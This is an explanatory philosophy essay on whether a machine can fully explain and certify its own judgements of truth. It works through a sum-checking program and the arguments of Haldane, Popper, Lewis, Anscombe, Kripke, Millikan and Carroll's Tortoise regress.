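# Can a machine fully explain its own judgements of truth?

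## What it would mean for a machine to explain its own judgements of truth

A reasoning machine takes in statements and produces judgements about them. A pocket calculator does this in a limited way. A theorem prover (a program that searches for mathematical proofs) does it for mathematics, and a language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, can judge nearly any sentence. People who rely on these machines want to know how the machine reached a judgement and whether the judgement is right. Usually an engineer, a mathematician or a second program answers those questions. How much of that work could the machine do on itself? This is a question for logic and philosophy as much as for computing, and it is easiest to see in a very simple case.

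### A program that checks sums

A simple example is a program that reads sums such as "7 + 5 = 12" and prints TRUE or FALSE. It adds the way children do on paper, using a table of 200 entries, one for every pair of digits with and without a carried 1. Each entry gives a digit to write and a digit to carry. The program starts at the right-hand column, looks up the two digits and any carry, writes the result, and repeats this for each column to the left. It then puts any leftover carry in front and compares the result with the number after the equals sign. For "7 + 5 = 12", the table gives "write 2, carry 1". There are no more columns, so the program puts the 1 in front to get 12, which matches the number in the sum, and prints TRUE. That output is a *verdict*, meaning a system's output that a given statement is true, false, or probable to some degree.

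The program is also a *mechanical system*, meaning that fixed rules and its current state determine each step. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) illustrated the idea with a wheel that clicks through three positions, one a second, unless a lever stops it, and a lamp that lights in one of the positions. A small table lists the next position for each combination of present position and lever setting. Anyone who has the table, the starting position and the lever settings can predict everything the lamp will do. Turing admitted that, strictly speaking, no such machines exist, because real things move continuously, but he thought the fiction useful. The computer then running at Manchester was a machine of the same sort, with about 2 to the power 165,000 states.

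A full explanation of the sum-checker has to meet three demands. *Description* means stating the mechanism: the program's text, the table, and the rules by which the computer carries out instructions. *Derivation* means deducing each verdict from that mechanism, as the walk through "7 + 5 = 12" did. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) claims that the text of any program is in principle enough to deduce all the consequences of running it. *Certification* means establishing that the program prints TRUE for the true sums and FALSE for the rest.

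Describing a program, deriving its verdicts and certifying that they are correct are easy to confuse when the program works. Suppose the program's addition table has a misprint, and the entry for 7 and 5 reads "write 3, carry 1". The program now prints FALSE for "7 + 5 = 12" and TRUE for "7 + 5 = 13". An engineer can still describe the program completely and derive both verdicts, but can't certify them, because they are wrong. Certification is also possible without the other two. Someone who never opens the program could feed it every sum of two numbers below 100 with every answer from 0 to 198, about two million sentences, and compare the verdicts with a trusted list. If they all matched, this would certify the program over that range without explaining how it works.

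For sums of any length, certification takes a proof, and a short one will do. Suppose the program has dealt with the last k columns. Let A and B be the numbers that the last k digits of the two inputs form, R the number written so far, and C the carry. The claim is that

A + B = R + C × 10ᵏ.

Before the first column all four are zero and the claim holds. If the next column contains the digits a and b, and the table correctly gives a digit r and a new carry c, then a + b + C = r + 10c. Multiplying this by 10ᵏ, adding it to the claim and cancelling what appears on both sides gives the same claim for k + 1 columns. So if the table entries are right, writing the leftover carry in front after the last column gives the true total. The 200 entries still have to be checked by hand, and that check finds the misprint, which gives 7 + 5 as 13 instead of 12.

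Turing described this style of checking in a 1949 talk at Cambridge. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) reproduces the text. Turing's example is a sum of five four-digit numbers that comes to 26104. A checker who has only the total must check the whole sum in one sitting, because of the carries. A checker who also has the column totals can confirm that 3 + 9 + 7 + 3 + 7 = 29, then check the other columns separately. For a program, the programmer writes down assertions about the states the machine can reach, and the checker verifies them one at a time. The checker must also verify that the process ends, using a quantity that keeps decreasing until the machine stops. In the sum-checker, the displayed equation is such an assertion, and the number of columns left is such a quantity.

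Turing's scheme has two roles. The *assessor*, here the human checker, is the system that judges whether verdicts are correct, and the *assessed*, here the routine, is the system that produces those verdicts. The definitions allow one system to fill both roles.

### What the outsider brings

The outside checker has met all three demands with the help of a standard of correctness, which is in neither the program nor the trace of its steps. For Hoare, the most important property of a program is whether it does what its user intended, and the code does not contain those intentions. His treatment of computer arithmetic shows why they matter. If a computer can represent only the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, its designer has to decide what happens to 3 + 1. The machine may give no result, stick at 3, or wrap round to 0, and Hoare's nine basic axioms for the integers hold in all three cases. On the wrap-round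 machine, a checker that used the built-in addition would print TRUE for "3 + 1 = 0". The same program would then satisfy a user who wants clock arithmetic but not a shopkeeper.

The neuroscientist David Marr made a related division, into three levels, for explaining anything that processes information. An online notebook, *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, illustrates it with a cash register, where the top level is a theory of addition, the middle level is the procedure of adding the least significant digits first and carrying, and the bottom level is the wires and transistors. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that the top level has to cover both which function the device computes and why it computes that function, and that explaining why requires looking outside the mechanism. Their example is a brainstem circuit that turns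 signals for eye velocity into signals for eye position by mathematical integration. Mapping every neuron in the circuit would not show why integration is the right operation. It is right because the eye's change of position is the integral of its velocity. Marr's levels do not line up neatly with the three demands, since the procedure and the wiring both belong to description. Asking why a cash register should add is also different from asking whether it adds correctly, but answering either question requires looking outside the machine.

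An outsider's certificate also has limits. The proof above concerns a program on paper, while a running program also depends on a compiler (which translates it into machine instructions), a chip and a power supply. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that this gap makes program verification impossible in principle. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that the argument only works against someone who thinks a proof makes testing unnecessary. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof covering all its functions, still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations it leaves out, and whether the interface is what anyone intended. Paulson's reply seems right, but it also means that a certificate always depends on assumptions about the machine, which somebody has to check by observation.

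### Formal systems and two kinds of completeness

To certify itself, a machine would have to handle arguments like the one about columns and carries, not only sums. Logicians study such machines as *formal systems*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* defines a formal system as a set of axioms, which are the sentences the system starts from, together with rules of inference, which produce new sentences from old ones. A mechanical procedure must be able to tell whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule, so checking a proof takes no insight.

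A tiny formal system for sums has as its axioms all the sentences of the form x + 0 = x. One rule lets the system infer from x + y = z the sum in which y and z are each one larger. Starting from 7 + 0 = 7, five uses of this rule give 7 + 5 = 12. Another rule lets the system rule out wrong answers. Once it has proved 7 + 5 = 12, it may infer 7 + 5 ≠ 13, and the same for every other wrong number.

A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is *sound* if it proves only true sentences. If we replace the axioms with x + 0 = x + 1, reading the right-hand side as the next number after x, the system proves 7 + 5 = 13 and 7 + 5 ≠ 12. It is still consistent, since every pair of numbers gets exactly one total, but it is unsound if "+" means addition. We can look for contradictions by comparing the system's sentences with each other, but soundness depends on what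 the sentences are about. *What Gödel's Incompleteness Result Does and Does Not Show* (Gaifman, 2000) gives the usual argument for soundness: the axioms are true and the rules lead from truths only to truths, so whatever the system proves is true, and therefore free of contradiction.

"Complete" has two meanings here. A formal system has *deductive completeness* if it proves or refutes every sentence of its language, as the unsabotaged system for sums does. An explanation has *explanatory completeness* if it covers every verdict of the system and everything that produces those verdicts.

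If the axioms are now cut down to the single sentence 0 + 0 = 0, the system still proves 0 + 5 = 5 but can never prove or refute 7 + 5 = 12. A program that prints whatever this system proves can be fully explained in a few lines, which account for everything it prints and for why it never prints 7 + 5 = 12 or its negation. The explanation is therefore complete even though the system is deductively incomplete. The opposite case is a sealed box that correctly answers yes or no to every question about adding whole numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the arithmetic of addition without multiplication is deductively complete, so the theory behind the answers settles every such question, but the box's owner has no explanation of them. Deductive completeness does not make a system useful either, since in standard logic an inconsistent system proves every sentence and is therefore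 trivially complete.

### The program turned on itself

As it stands, the sum-checker can meet none of the demands itself, because it accepts only sums as input, and "This program prints TRUE only for true sums" is not a sum. Somebody would have to extend the program, starting with the ability to take its own text as input.

Computers ordinarily keep their instructions in the same store as their data, so a program can read its own instructions. In an example of Turing's, the number 6809430217 is an instruction to add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result in 4302, with the final 17 indicating the operation. Another instruction can fetch that number like any other. Sentences can also be coded as numbers. If the codes 10 to 19 stand for the digits 0 to 9, 20 for the plus sign and 21 for the equals sign, then "7 + 5 = 12" becomes 172015211112. The statement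 that this sentence has exactly one equals sign becomes the statement that 21 occurs exactly once among the number's pairs of digits. The logician Kurt Gödel coded whole proofs in a similar way. Gaifman explains that with such a code, a theory of numbers can express facts about its own sentences and proofs.

So the enlarged program can hold a description of the sum-checker and derive its verdict on "7 + 5 = 12" by simulating it step by step. If its makers also give it a formal system with general statements about numbers, it can go through the proof about columns and carries. But the parts that do this now belong to the program too, and they produce their own verdicts, such as that the sum-checker is right, so an account that covers only the sum-checker is no longer explanatorily complete. The human checker didn't have this problem because nobody had asked for an explanation of the human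 checker.

A simpler worry is that a machine checking its own verdicts may repeat its mistakes. If the program with the misprinted table tests its verdicts by working them out again, it gets the same verdicts and finds nothing wrong. An outsider with an ordinary addition table would catch the error at once, though one who had learnt at school that 7 + 5 is 13 would not. Outsiders can be as wrong as anybody, but they are useful when their mistakes differ from the machine's.

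Language models are mechanical systems too, but nobody wrote their tables. A model turns a text into lists of numbers and passes these through many layers of arithmetic to get a probability for each possible next piece of text. The program picks a piece, adds it to the text and starts again. (If the pick involves a random draw, the draw can be counted as an input.) The numbers that govern the arithmetic, the *weights*, come from training and stay fixed while the model answers. The intermediate numbers computed for a particular text are the model's *activations*. Many models also write out some working before they answer. This *written reasoning* becomes further input, so it can influence the answer. It may look just like a derivation, such as "seven and five make twelve, so the sentence is true", but it may not match what happened in the activations. An explanation is *faithful* only if it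 matches the process it describes.

An engineer with a language model's weights has a crude form of both description and derivation, because the weights specify the mechanism and the engineer can repeat the arithmetic. But the weights are billions of numbers rather than a list of 200 entries that a person could check, and they give little basis for a proof like the one for the sum-checker.

### Two intuitions

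In *Ask LW*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, the opening post reports a friend's argument that a physical system can never fully understand itself, because it would have to use some of its own resources for the understanding. Gaifman finds a similar claim plausible for human reasoners: the act of self-reflection stays outside the picture it reveals. On this view, a bigger picture would still leave out the one judging. The poster's answer was to keep enlarging the picture by adding to the brain a larger co-brain that perceives all its workings, then another that perceives the co-brain, and so on without end. Each co-brain goes unperceived until the next is added, but the poster thought this no worse than understanding the natural numbers without having written them all down.

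A commenter thought the tower was unnecessary because some programs contain their own complete text, so a machine can read its own code. The commenter asked how the friend distinguished understanding a thing from being able to specify it fully. Another commenter did see a difference, writing that no physical system can simulate itself at full resolution, but that the gas laws show more understanding of a gas than a simulation of every particle would. Reading its own code lets a machine describe itself, but it is less clear that this answers whether the code is right, since a perfect copy of the text would include the misprinted table. The poster reported that the friend was still not convinced.

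## Explaining why a machine judges something true, and whether it is right

A misprinted table can make the sum-checker go wrong, but so can a correct table if the memory cell that should hold the carry is stuck at 0. Given "23 + 14 = 37", the program looks up 3 and 4 and writes 7, looks up 2 and 1 and writes 3, finds that its result matches the 37 in the sum, and prints TRUE. Given "27 + 15 = 32", it looks up 7 and 5, writes 2, loses the carry, looks up 2 and 1, writes 3, finds a match again and prints TRUE. Only the first verdict is right, since 27 and 15 make 42. An engineer explains both verdicts in the same way, from the digits, the table, the stuck cell and the comparison.

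The program can even reach a correct verdict from an incorrect total. It prints FALSE for "27 + 15 = 50", which is right, but only because 50 doesn't match the 32 it wrongly calculated. Of the 1,900 statements that add two single digits and give an answer from 0 to 18, the faulty program judges 1,810 correctly. It makes two errors on each of the 45 pairs of digits that add up to 10 or more, rejecting the true total and accepting the number ten below it.

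The *cause* of a verdict is whatever made the machine print it, which is different from the standard the verdict has to meet to be correct. An engineer who knew every cause but nothing about addition could predict all 1,900 verdicts without knowing which 90 are wrong.

If human brains are physical systems too, the same gap should appear in explanations of human judgements. Some philosophers have seen this as an objection to materialism, the view that everything that exists, including minds, is material.

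### Haldane's argument

The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane put the objection in a few sentences. Haldane (1932), in *The Inequality of Man*, wrote that if his opinions result from chemical processes in his brain, they are "determined by the laws of chemistry, not those of logic". Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. If materialism is true, all my opinions result from chemical processes in my brain.
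2. The laws of chemistry determine how those processes turn out, and the laws of logic do not.
3. I can know that something is true only if logic determines my opinion about it.
4. My belief in materialism, if I hold it, is one of my opinions.

So if materialism is true, I cannot know that it is. Haldane stated the first two premises in roughly these words and left the reader to supply the others. The conclusion is about knowledge, so materialism could still be true. Haldane granted that he knew of no biological facts inconsistent with it, and he thought most of the other arguments against it "fairly worthless".

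Haldane argued that chemistry could guarantee survival but not truth, and he used an example to show that a belief can be safe to hold without being true. Between about 1400 and 1550, people in England who did not believe in transubstantiation (the doctrine that the bread and wine of the Mass become the body and blood of Christ) were liable to be burned. For the next century, disbelief was safer. The doctrine, if it was ever true, did not stop being true because of Luther and Calvin. Haldane also imagined a biochemist skilled enough to build a copy of him atom for atom. On the materialist view, the copy would have all his memories, but Haldane did not see how it could know anything.

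A working sum-checker poses a problem for this argument. The laws of physics determine its every step, yet its verdicts also agree with arithmetic, because someone built it so that they would. The argument's weak point is the word "determine", which could mean "cause" or "fit". If it means "cause", then the laws of logic don't determine what a sum-checker does, but it isn't obvious why knowledge should require them to, since no theory says that logic moves atoms. If it means "fit", so that logic determines an opinion when the opinion follows from the evidence, then chemistry and logic can determine the same opinion, and the second premise is false.

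Haldane slowly came to accept this himself. The philosopher Victor Reppert describes the change in a blog post, *Haldane vs. Haldane* (2023). In 1927 Haldane had written that if the motions of atoms determined his mental processes, his beliefs might be sound chemically without being sound logically, and he would then have no reason to suppose that his brain consisted of atoms. By 1940 he was a materialist, and in *Why I am a Materialist* (1940) he credited the change to Engels, Lenin and fifteen years of scientific progress. Part of that progress concerned perception. If an experimenter puts an electrode on the part of a cat's brain that handles hearing and plays the amplified current through a loudspeaker, people in the room hear what the cat is hearing. So a brain can contain a physical copy of something outside it. That helps to explain how a perception could be accurate, but not how a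 chain of reasoning could be valid, and *Haldane vs. Haldane* points out that the 1940 essay never rebuts the original argument.

Haldane retracted the 1927 passage in a 1954 article called "I Repent an Error", after the writer C. S. Lewis had quoted it prominently in his book *Miracles*. According to a summary by Benjamin Fain that Reppert reproduces, Haldane argued that computers obey the laws of physics while fully following the laws of logic, and that a brain can do the same.

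### Popper's question

The philosopher Karl Popper accepted the computer as a counterexample and thought he could repair the argument anyway. The repair, *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism*, is section 21 of *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), a book he wrote with the neurophysiologist John Eccles. Most of it is a dialogue between a physicalist, who holds that only physical things exist, and an interactionist, who holds that minds and bodies act on each other. The interactionist also believes in what Popper called World 3, which contains the products of human thought, such as theories, problems and standards of logic. (World 1 is the physical world and World 2 is the world of mental states.)

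The interactionist points out that computers follow logic because people who knew some logic designed them to. The physicalist answers that natural selection and schooling have done for brains what designers do for computers. The interactionist then says that computers and brains both make mistakes, and asks what standard they fall short of when they do.

The physicalist first suggests checking the machine against other computers, other brains, or books on logic. But a book can also contain a mistake, and the interactionist asks what standard would make it one. This reply works because if the sum-checker's owner compares it with a second machine and the two disagree, the owner can't tell from the disagreement alone which machine to repair.

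The physicalist next proposes that the proper standards are the principles nearly all logicians are disposed to accept. The interactionist asks whether logicians accept these principles because the principles are valid, or whether the principles are valid because logicians accept them. The first answer makes validity something other than the disposition to accept them. The second would also imply, in arithmetic, that 27 and 15 would make 32 if everyone came to drop carries. The physicalist sees the difficulty and says instead that the proper standards are ways of connecting beliefs that have proved useful in the struggle for life.

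Popper's objection to usefulness is more careful than Haldane's story about burning. A valid inference always passes truth from its premises to its conclusion, but it may not pass on usefulness. One can validly infer "1 = 1" from a useful scientific theory, and that conclusion is true but useless. So an inference can be valid without being useful. The physicalist could reply that logic as a whole is useful, even if some valid inferences aren't. Popper doesn't allow this reply, because a physicalist is not supposed to believe in such a thing as logic as a whole.

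Another proposal is to build a logical computer and define the standards of logic as whatever it does. But the computer may break down, and if its behaviour is the standard, a breakdown changes the standard and nothing the computer does can count as an error. The interactionist adds that two physically very different computers can work to the same standard of logic, while two others can differ by a tiny physical detail and only one of them works.

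Popper concluded that materialism may be true, but that materialists have no right to claim that rational argument supports it, because from a materialist point of view the standards of rational argument are an illusion.

Popper's question is a good one, and he is right that no particular machine, book or crowd of logicians will do as the final standard. The step from there to World 3 is less convincing. In the course of the dialogue the interactionist says that an inference is valid if and only if it has no counterexample, that is, no inference of the same form with true premises and a false conclusion. He offers this as a typical World 3 principle. But a physicalist can accept the principle and use it to say what a faulty reasoner falls short of: the reasoner has accepted an inference that has a counterexample. Similarly, the stuck sum-checker falls short of the number of marbles you get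 by putting 27 with 15. It may be that forms of inference and numbers are abstract objects. If so, physicalists have a problem about what numbers are, and they would have it even if they only wanted to count marbles. It doesn't follow that anything non-physical is at work in a calculator or a brain. (What it takes to define "true" for a whole language is a separate matter, which belongs to logic.)

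### Being caused to believe something

Popper's co-author Eccles argued more bluntly against determinism, the view that earlier events fix everything that happens. Walter Pound (2018) quotes the passage in *Is Determinism self-refuting?*, a thread on an online philosophy forum. According to Eccles, people who deny free will either do so freely, which is a contradiction, or do so as an automatic response of a nervous system shaped by genes and conditioning. He thought that nobody can argue rationally with a being whose responses are all reflexes.

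The philosopher Patricia Churchland replied in the journal *Mind* in 1981. Knaster (1986), in *How the Self-Defeating Argument Against Determinism Defeats Itself*, lists her article as a critique of Popper, while Smith, in *Two Recent Self-Referential Arguments*, treats Eccles as the target. Churchland argued that determinism implies that people's reasoning has causes, not that they don't reason. To conclude that they don't reason, Eccles would have to show that acting for a reason means acting without a cause, but he had assumed this. She compared him with a vitalist, someone who believes that living things contain a vital spirit. A vitalist might tell an opponent, "You say there is no vital spirit, but without one you would be dead, and the dead can't argue." This argument only works on someone who already agrees that life requires a vital spirit.

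Smith thinks Churchland describes her opponents unfairly, because they need not believe that free acts have no causes. They need only deny that the causes are sufficient, so that the person could have acted otherwise. But Smith agrees with her that the argument begs the question. He also discusses a subtler version by James Jordan, who argued in 1969 that if determinism is true, the conditions that fix our beliefs have "no assured congruence with the proposition's own merits". This complaint is clearer than Haldane's, and it can be checked. The proof about columns and carries assures the congruence for a sum-checker with a correct table and a working carry cell, but the congruence fails for the machine with the stuck cell. Both machines' judgements have physical causes, so being caused can't be what makes the difference. Nobody has such a proof for a human brain, but that is no reason to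 think the congruence is missing.

Popper replied to Churchland in *Mind* in 1983 that he had already answered her objection. A contributor to Walter Pound's thread argues that he had answered a different one, and this seems right. Popper had answered the objection that computers obey both physics and logic, whereas Churchland objected that he and Eccles had no justification for treating causing and reasoning as alternatives. But her objection leaves Popper's best question unanswered, because someone can agree that reasoning is a causal process and still ask what makes a piece of reasoning bad.

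*Self-Defeating Beliefs and Misleading Reasons* (Chevarie-Cossette, 2018) defends this style of argument. It starts from the principle that if we know there could be reasons to believe something only if it were false, then we have no reason to believe it. If you know that a beer is either tepid or weak, you know enough not to order it, even if you don't know which it is. Likewise, if you know that a theory is either false or without any reasons in its favour, you know enough not to believe it. The principle is plausible, and it answers anyone who thinks that self-defeat arguments never prove anything. It works well against the theory that there are no reasons at all, since that theory directly implies that no one has a reason to believe it. Using the principle against materialism still requires showing that there would be no reasons if everything were material, which Churchland refused to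 grant.

### Causes and grounds

In *Miracles*, Lewis gave his own version of the argument, which held that a thought is not valid if irrational causes can fully explain it. Since a naturalist (for Lewis, someone who believes that nature is all there is) traces every thought back to such causes, naturalism would leave no valid thoughts, including the ones in its favour. The argument's best-known critic, the Catholic philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, challenged it at the Socratic Club in Oxford on 2 February 1948. She too thought naturalism untenable, as *What Lewis Really Did to Miracles* (Smilde, 2011) explains, but she thought this was a bad way to attack it.

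One of her complaints was about the word "irrational". Wayfarer, a contributor to another online discussion, quotes her list of what people normally mean by irrational causes of thoughts, such as passion, self-interest and obstinate loyalty to a party. These are reasons for suspicion because we know from experience that they tend to produce bad opinions. The firing of a nerve cell is not on the list. It is *non-rational*, as rain is, and gives no ground for suspicion unless we find that it usually accompanies unreasonable beliefs. The same applies to the sum-checker. An engineer's report that a current flowed through a certain wire doesn't help the owner decide whether to trust the verdict. A report that the carry cell is stuck helps a good deal, but only because the owner already knows that sums sometimes need carries.

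Anscombe pointed out that "why do you believe that?" can ask for the grounds of a belief, meaning the considerations that support it, or for its causes. An explanation is full when it tells people everything they wanted to know, and someone who has a full explanation of the causes can still ask for the grounds and get an answer. A neurologist might trace each event in a student's brain that led to the words "the angles add up to 180 degrees", but this wouldn't make the proof in the student's notebook any better or worse.

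Lewis conceded some of this but kept the argument. He admitted that "valid" was a bad word for what he meant, and for the 1960 edition he replaced ten paragraphs of the chapter with twenty-five new ones. Smilde found that he also removed the word "irrational" from the two chapters where it mattered most. The main change, according to *The Second Edition of Miracles* (2013), was a reply to Anscombe's claim that causes and grounds do not compete. Lewis separated two senses of "because". "Grandfather is ill because he ate lobster" gives a cause, and "Grandfather must be ill because he hasn't got up" gives a ground. He worried that if earlier events are always enough to produce a belief, its grounds seem to play no part in producing it, and the person would have believed the same thing whether or not the grounds were any good.

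That last step is where Lewis goes wrong, at least about machines. Changing the sum on the working checker from "27 + 15 = 42" to "27 + 16 = 42" changes the verdict from TRUE to FALSE. The digits that make the sum true or false also help cause the verdict, so the verdict depends on the grounds. Anscombe showed that a belief can have both causes and good grounds, but she didn't explain why the two should ever go together, which is what Lewis wanted to know. In the sum-checker, they go together because someone built it that way. The answer is harder to give for people, and philosophers are still arguing over it. *Is Deterministic Naturalism Compatible with Rational Belief Based on Reasoning?* (2024) takes up a dispute that began when Peter van Inwagen criticised Lewis's argument in 2011.

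### Which function is the machine computing?

The machine with the stuck cell would suit some users, as would the computer that wraps round to 0, so it isn't obviously broken. Cipher clerks used to add columns of digits without carrying because it made messages easier to scramble and unscramble. In their arithmetic, "27 + 15 = 32" is true, and all 1,900 verdicts on single digits are correct.

Saul Kripke built a general argument from cases like this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He asked what makes it true that a person who says "plus" means addition. Perhaps the person means *quus*, which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If the person has never added larger numbers, their past answers fit both addition and quus. A natural reply is that the person is disposed to answer 125 to "68 + 57", or that a machine built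 to embody the person's intentions would print 125.

Kripke thought a machine's physical workings could not settle which function it computes, for two reasons. First, any physical machine is finite. It can only take numbers up to a certain size before it runs out of memory or falls apart, and infinitely many functions agree on those numbers but differ on larger ones. Second, machines malfunction. When a wire melts or a gear slips, the machine may print something its owner does not count as the function's value. But an odd designer might have wanted the wire to melt at just that point. For Kripke, whether the melting is a fault depends on the program the designer had in mind, so you can't tell by examining the machine as a physical object.

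To judge the machine's answers by what it would print if it were working normally, someone must already know what it is supposed to do. The machine's dispositions alone don't identify the normal cases, because its disposition to drop carries when the cell sticks is as real as any other.

The program listing doesn't help much either. It is a text, and we can learn from it what the machine should do only if we know how to read it and know that the machine was meant to follow it. So Kripke sends us back to the designer. But his original puzzle was about people, so it applies to the designer too. What fact about the designer's mind or past behaviour makes it true that the designer meant addition and not quus? Kripke, drawing on Wittgenstein, thought there was no such fact about the individual, and looked instead to how a community accepts or corrects what its members say. This is close to the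 view about logicians' dispositions that Popper rejected, though Kripke did not define the correct answer as the one the community gives. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the central place to the person who relies on the machine.

### Standards from design and natural selection

If neither a machine's parts nor its present behaviour determines what it is supposed to do, its history might. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived and had offspring. This is why a heart that has stopped pumping is defective, even if it still thumps. The philosopher Ruth Millikan built a theory on this idea in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). A thing's *proper function* is, roughly, what its ancestors did that explains why it exists. A thing can fail to perform its proper function, even most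 of the time. For example, the proper function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, though very few ever do.

In a 1990 paper, Millikan applied this to Kripke's puzzle, using hoverflies. A male hoverfly that sees a female sets off on a course to intercept her, and the angle of his turn depends on how fast her image crosses his eye. One can invent a rule that agrees with the real one at every speed that past hoverflies met but differs at some other speed. To decide which rule the fly is supposed to follow, Millikan says we should look at what explains past flies' success, rather than at their behaviour. They caught females because their turns fitted the geometry of interception, and the invented exception plays no part in that explanation. So a fly that broke the real rule at a speed no earlier fly had met would still be making a mistake.

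This is a serious answer to both Popper and Kripke. It gives a physicalist a standard that a faulty mechanism fails to meet, without treating any book or machine as infallible or appealing to anything non-physical. But it has some well-known difficulties.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that natural selection can't make fine enough distinctions. Frogs snap at small dark moving things, and in the ponds where frogs evolved these were mostly flies. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake if its eye is supposed to detect flies, but not if it is supposed to detect small dark moving things. The same history seems to fit both. Millikan replies that we should look at what happens after the frog swallows, since only food ever did its stomach any good. This is reasonable for frogs, but it is harder to see how it would tell addition from a deviant function that differs only for numbers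 far too large to matter to any animal. There she has to rely on the claim that the simpler rule gives the better explanation, and Kripke's sceptic will ask what makes an explanation better.

Another objection uses an atom-for-atom copy like Haldane's, but one formed by chance rather than made by a biochemist. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and the atoms there happen to form an exact double of a living person. The double would walk home and talk about arithmetic. But it has no history, so on Millikan's theory its parts have no functions and its thoughts can be neither correct nor mistaken. Millikan accepts this, but many of her critics find it hard to believe that a being that does sums could never get one wrong.

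The most important difficulty for explaining judgements of truth is that something can do what it is for and still be wrong. A dishonest shopkeeper might order a till that adds a pound to every bill over twenty pounds. The till would do what its designer wanted, but its totals for those bills would be false. Haldane's example of heresy hunters shows the same for natural selection, since a brain that adopted whatever opinion was safest would have been very useful even when that opinion was false. Millikan would answer that beliefs, in general, have helped our ancestors by being true. This is probably right for beliefs about food and cliffs, but less obviously right for beliefs about theology.

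The question takes a new form with language models, because training adjusts their weights to improve a score. If that history gives a model a function, it is to score well, which is the same as being right only where the scoring rewards truth.

Design and selection may settle what the marks and signals inside a machine mean, for instance whether its "+" stands for ordinary addition or for the clerk's kind. Once that is settled, the machine's history has no further bearing on whether its answers are true. For example, 27 and 15 make 42 regardless of who built the machine or what they hoped for. The rigged till's totals are false because "total" means the same to the customer as to everyone else.

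This leaves materialism in a better position than Haldane and Popper thought, though their question remains. Whether a machine is perfect or broken, identifying its correct verdicts takes a standard of correctness as well as an account of the causes inside it. But nothing in the arguments shows that the standard has to be non-physical, or that minds would do better if they were non-physical. If a person did sums with an immaterial soul, the soul might forget to carry and conclude that 27 and 15 make 32, and a complete account of what went on in it would not be enough to determine whether that answer was right.

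## Whether accepting an explanation needs a further judgement

Suppose a sum-checker prints TRUE for "23 + 14 = 37" and its owner asks whether that verdict is correct. An engineer shows the owner the table entries the program looked up, goes through the proof about columns and carries, and says yes. The engineer has now given a second verdict. Before relying on it, the owner has to make a third, judging that the proof works and that the engineer has read the table properly.

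This further judgement does no harm if the owner only wanted to know about the sum. But if the machine has to explain itself, accepting its own explanation gives it one more judgement to explain. It can add a passage about that judgement, but then it has to accept the longer explanation. The result is a *regress*, a series in which each step calls for another of the same kind. Storage is the difficulty for a machine that tries to hold a picture of itself, but here even a machine with unlimited storage would still have something left to accept.

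A regress like this can start inside a single step of reasoning, as the logician Lewis Carroll showed in his dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895).

### The Tortoise's demand

The dialogue begins after the race in Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles has to cover an endless series of distances to catch the Tortoise. He has caught it and is sitting on its back. He says he caught it because the distances kept getting shorter. The Tortoise asks what would have happened if they had kept getting longer, and offers to show him a course like that, which most people think they can finish in two or three steps.

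The course is a short argument from the start of Euclid's *Elements*, where Euclid constructs a triangle with three equal sides. Achilles writes it in his notebook:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

In Euclid's construction, the "same thing" is the triangle's base. Achilles agrees that anyone who accepts A and B must accept Z. The Tortoise then gets him to admit that two kinds of reader might not accept Z. The first grants that Z follows from A and B but doesn't accept A and B. The second accepts A and B but doesn't accept that if they are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat it as the second kind of reader and to force it, by logic, to accept Z.

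Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept the connection, which they call C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, provided he writes C in the notebook. He does, and says that it must now accept Z. When the Tortoise asks why, Achilles answers that if A, B and C are all true, Z must be true. The Tortoise points out that this is another "if" statement, and that someone who failed to see its truth could accept A, B and C and still not accept Z. Achilles thinks this would be extraordinarily obtuse but admits that it could happen, so he writes the new statement down as D.

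The Tortoise accepts D and asks what would happen if it still refused to accept Z. Achilles says that Logic would force it to, and would tell it that it had no choice. The Tortoise replies that anything Logic tells it is worth writing down, so Achilles adds E, the statement that if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. When the narrator returns some months later, the two have reached step 1,001, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

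Each new line lists one more premise than the line before, so the steps get longer, as the Tortoise promised. The Tortoise grants every premise Achilles offers but won't draw the conclusion.

Philosophers now treat Carroll's dialogue as a classic, but nobody replied to it in his lifetime, according to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, an introduction to the dialogue by Abeles and Moktefi (2017). Logicians had responded at once to another logical puzzle he published a year earlier.

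### Why a rule is not a premise

The usual diagnosis is that Achilles went wrong when he asked for C, because A and B already guarantee Z. If every valid argument needed a premise stating that its conclusion follows, the argument with C added would need another one, and nobody could ever finish an argument. The reasoner gets from A and B to Z by a rule of inference, which is not another premise. Platonic Realms' *Carroll’s Paradox* similarly concludes that even perfect axioms are not enough for a logical system unless it also specifies how to deduce things from them.

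Suppose we delete the rule that lets the tiny formal system for sums derive 7 + 1 = 8 from 7 + 0 = 7, and add the axiom "if 7 + 0 = 7, then 7 + 1 = 8" instead. The system now contains both this axiom and 7 + 0 = 7, but it can't prove 7 + 1 = 8 because it has no rule for deriving a third sentence from those two. Adding another axiom, that these two sentences together imply 7 + 1 = 8, would not help either. The system needs the rule *modus ponens*, which allows it to derive Y from X and "if X then Y".

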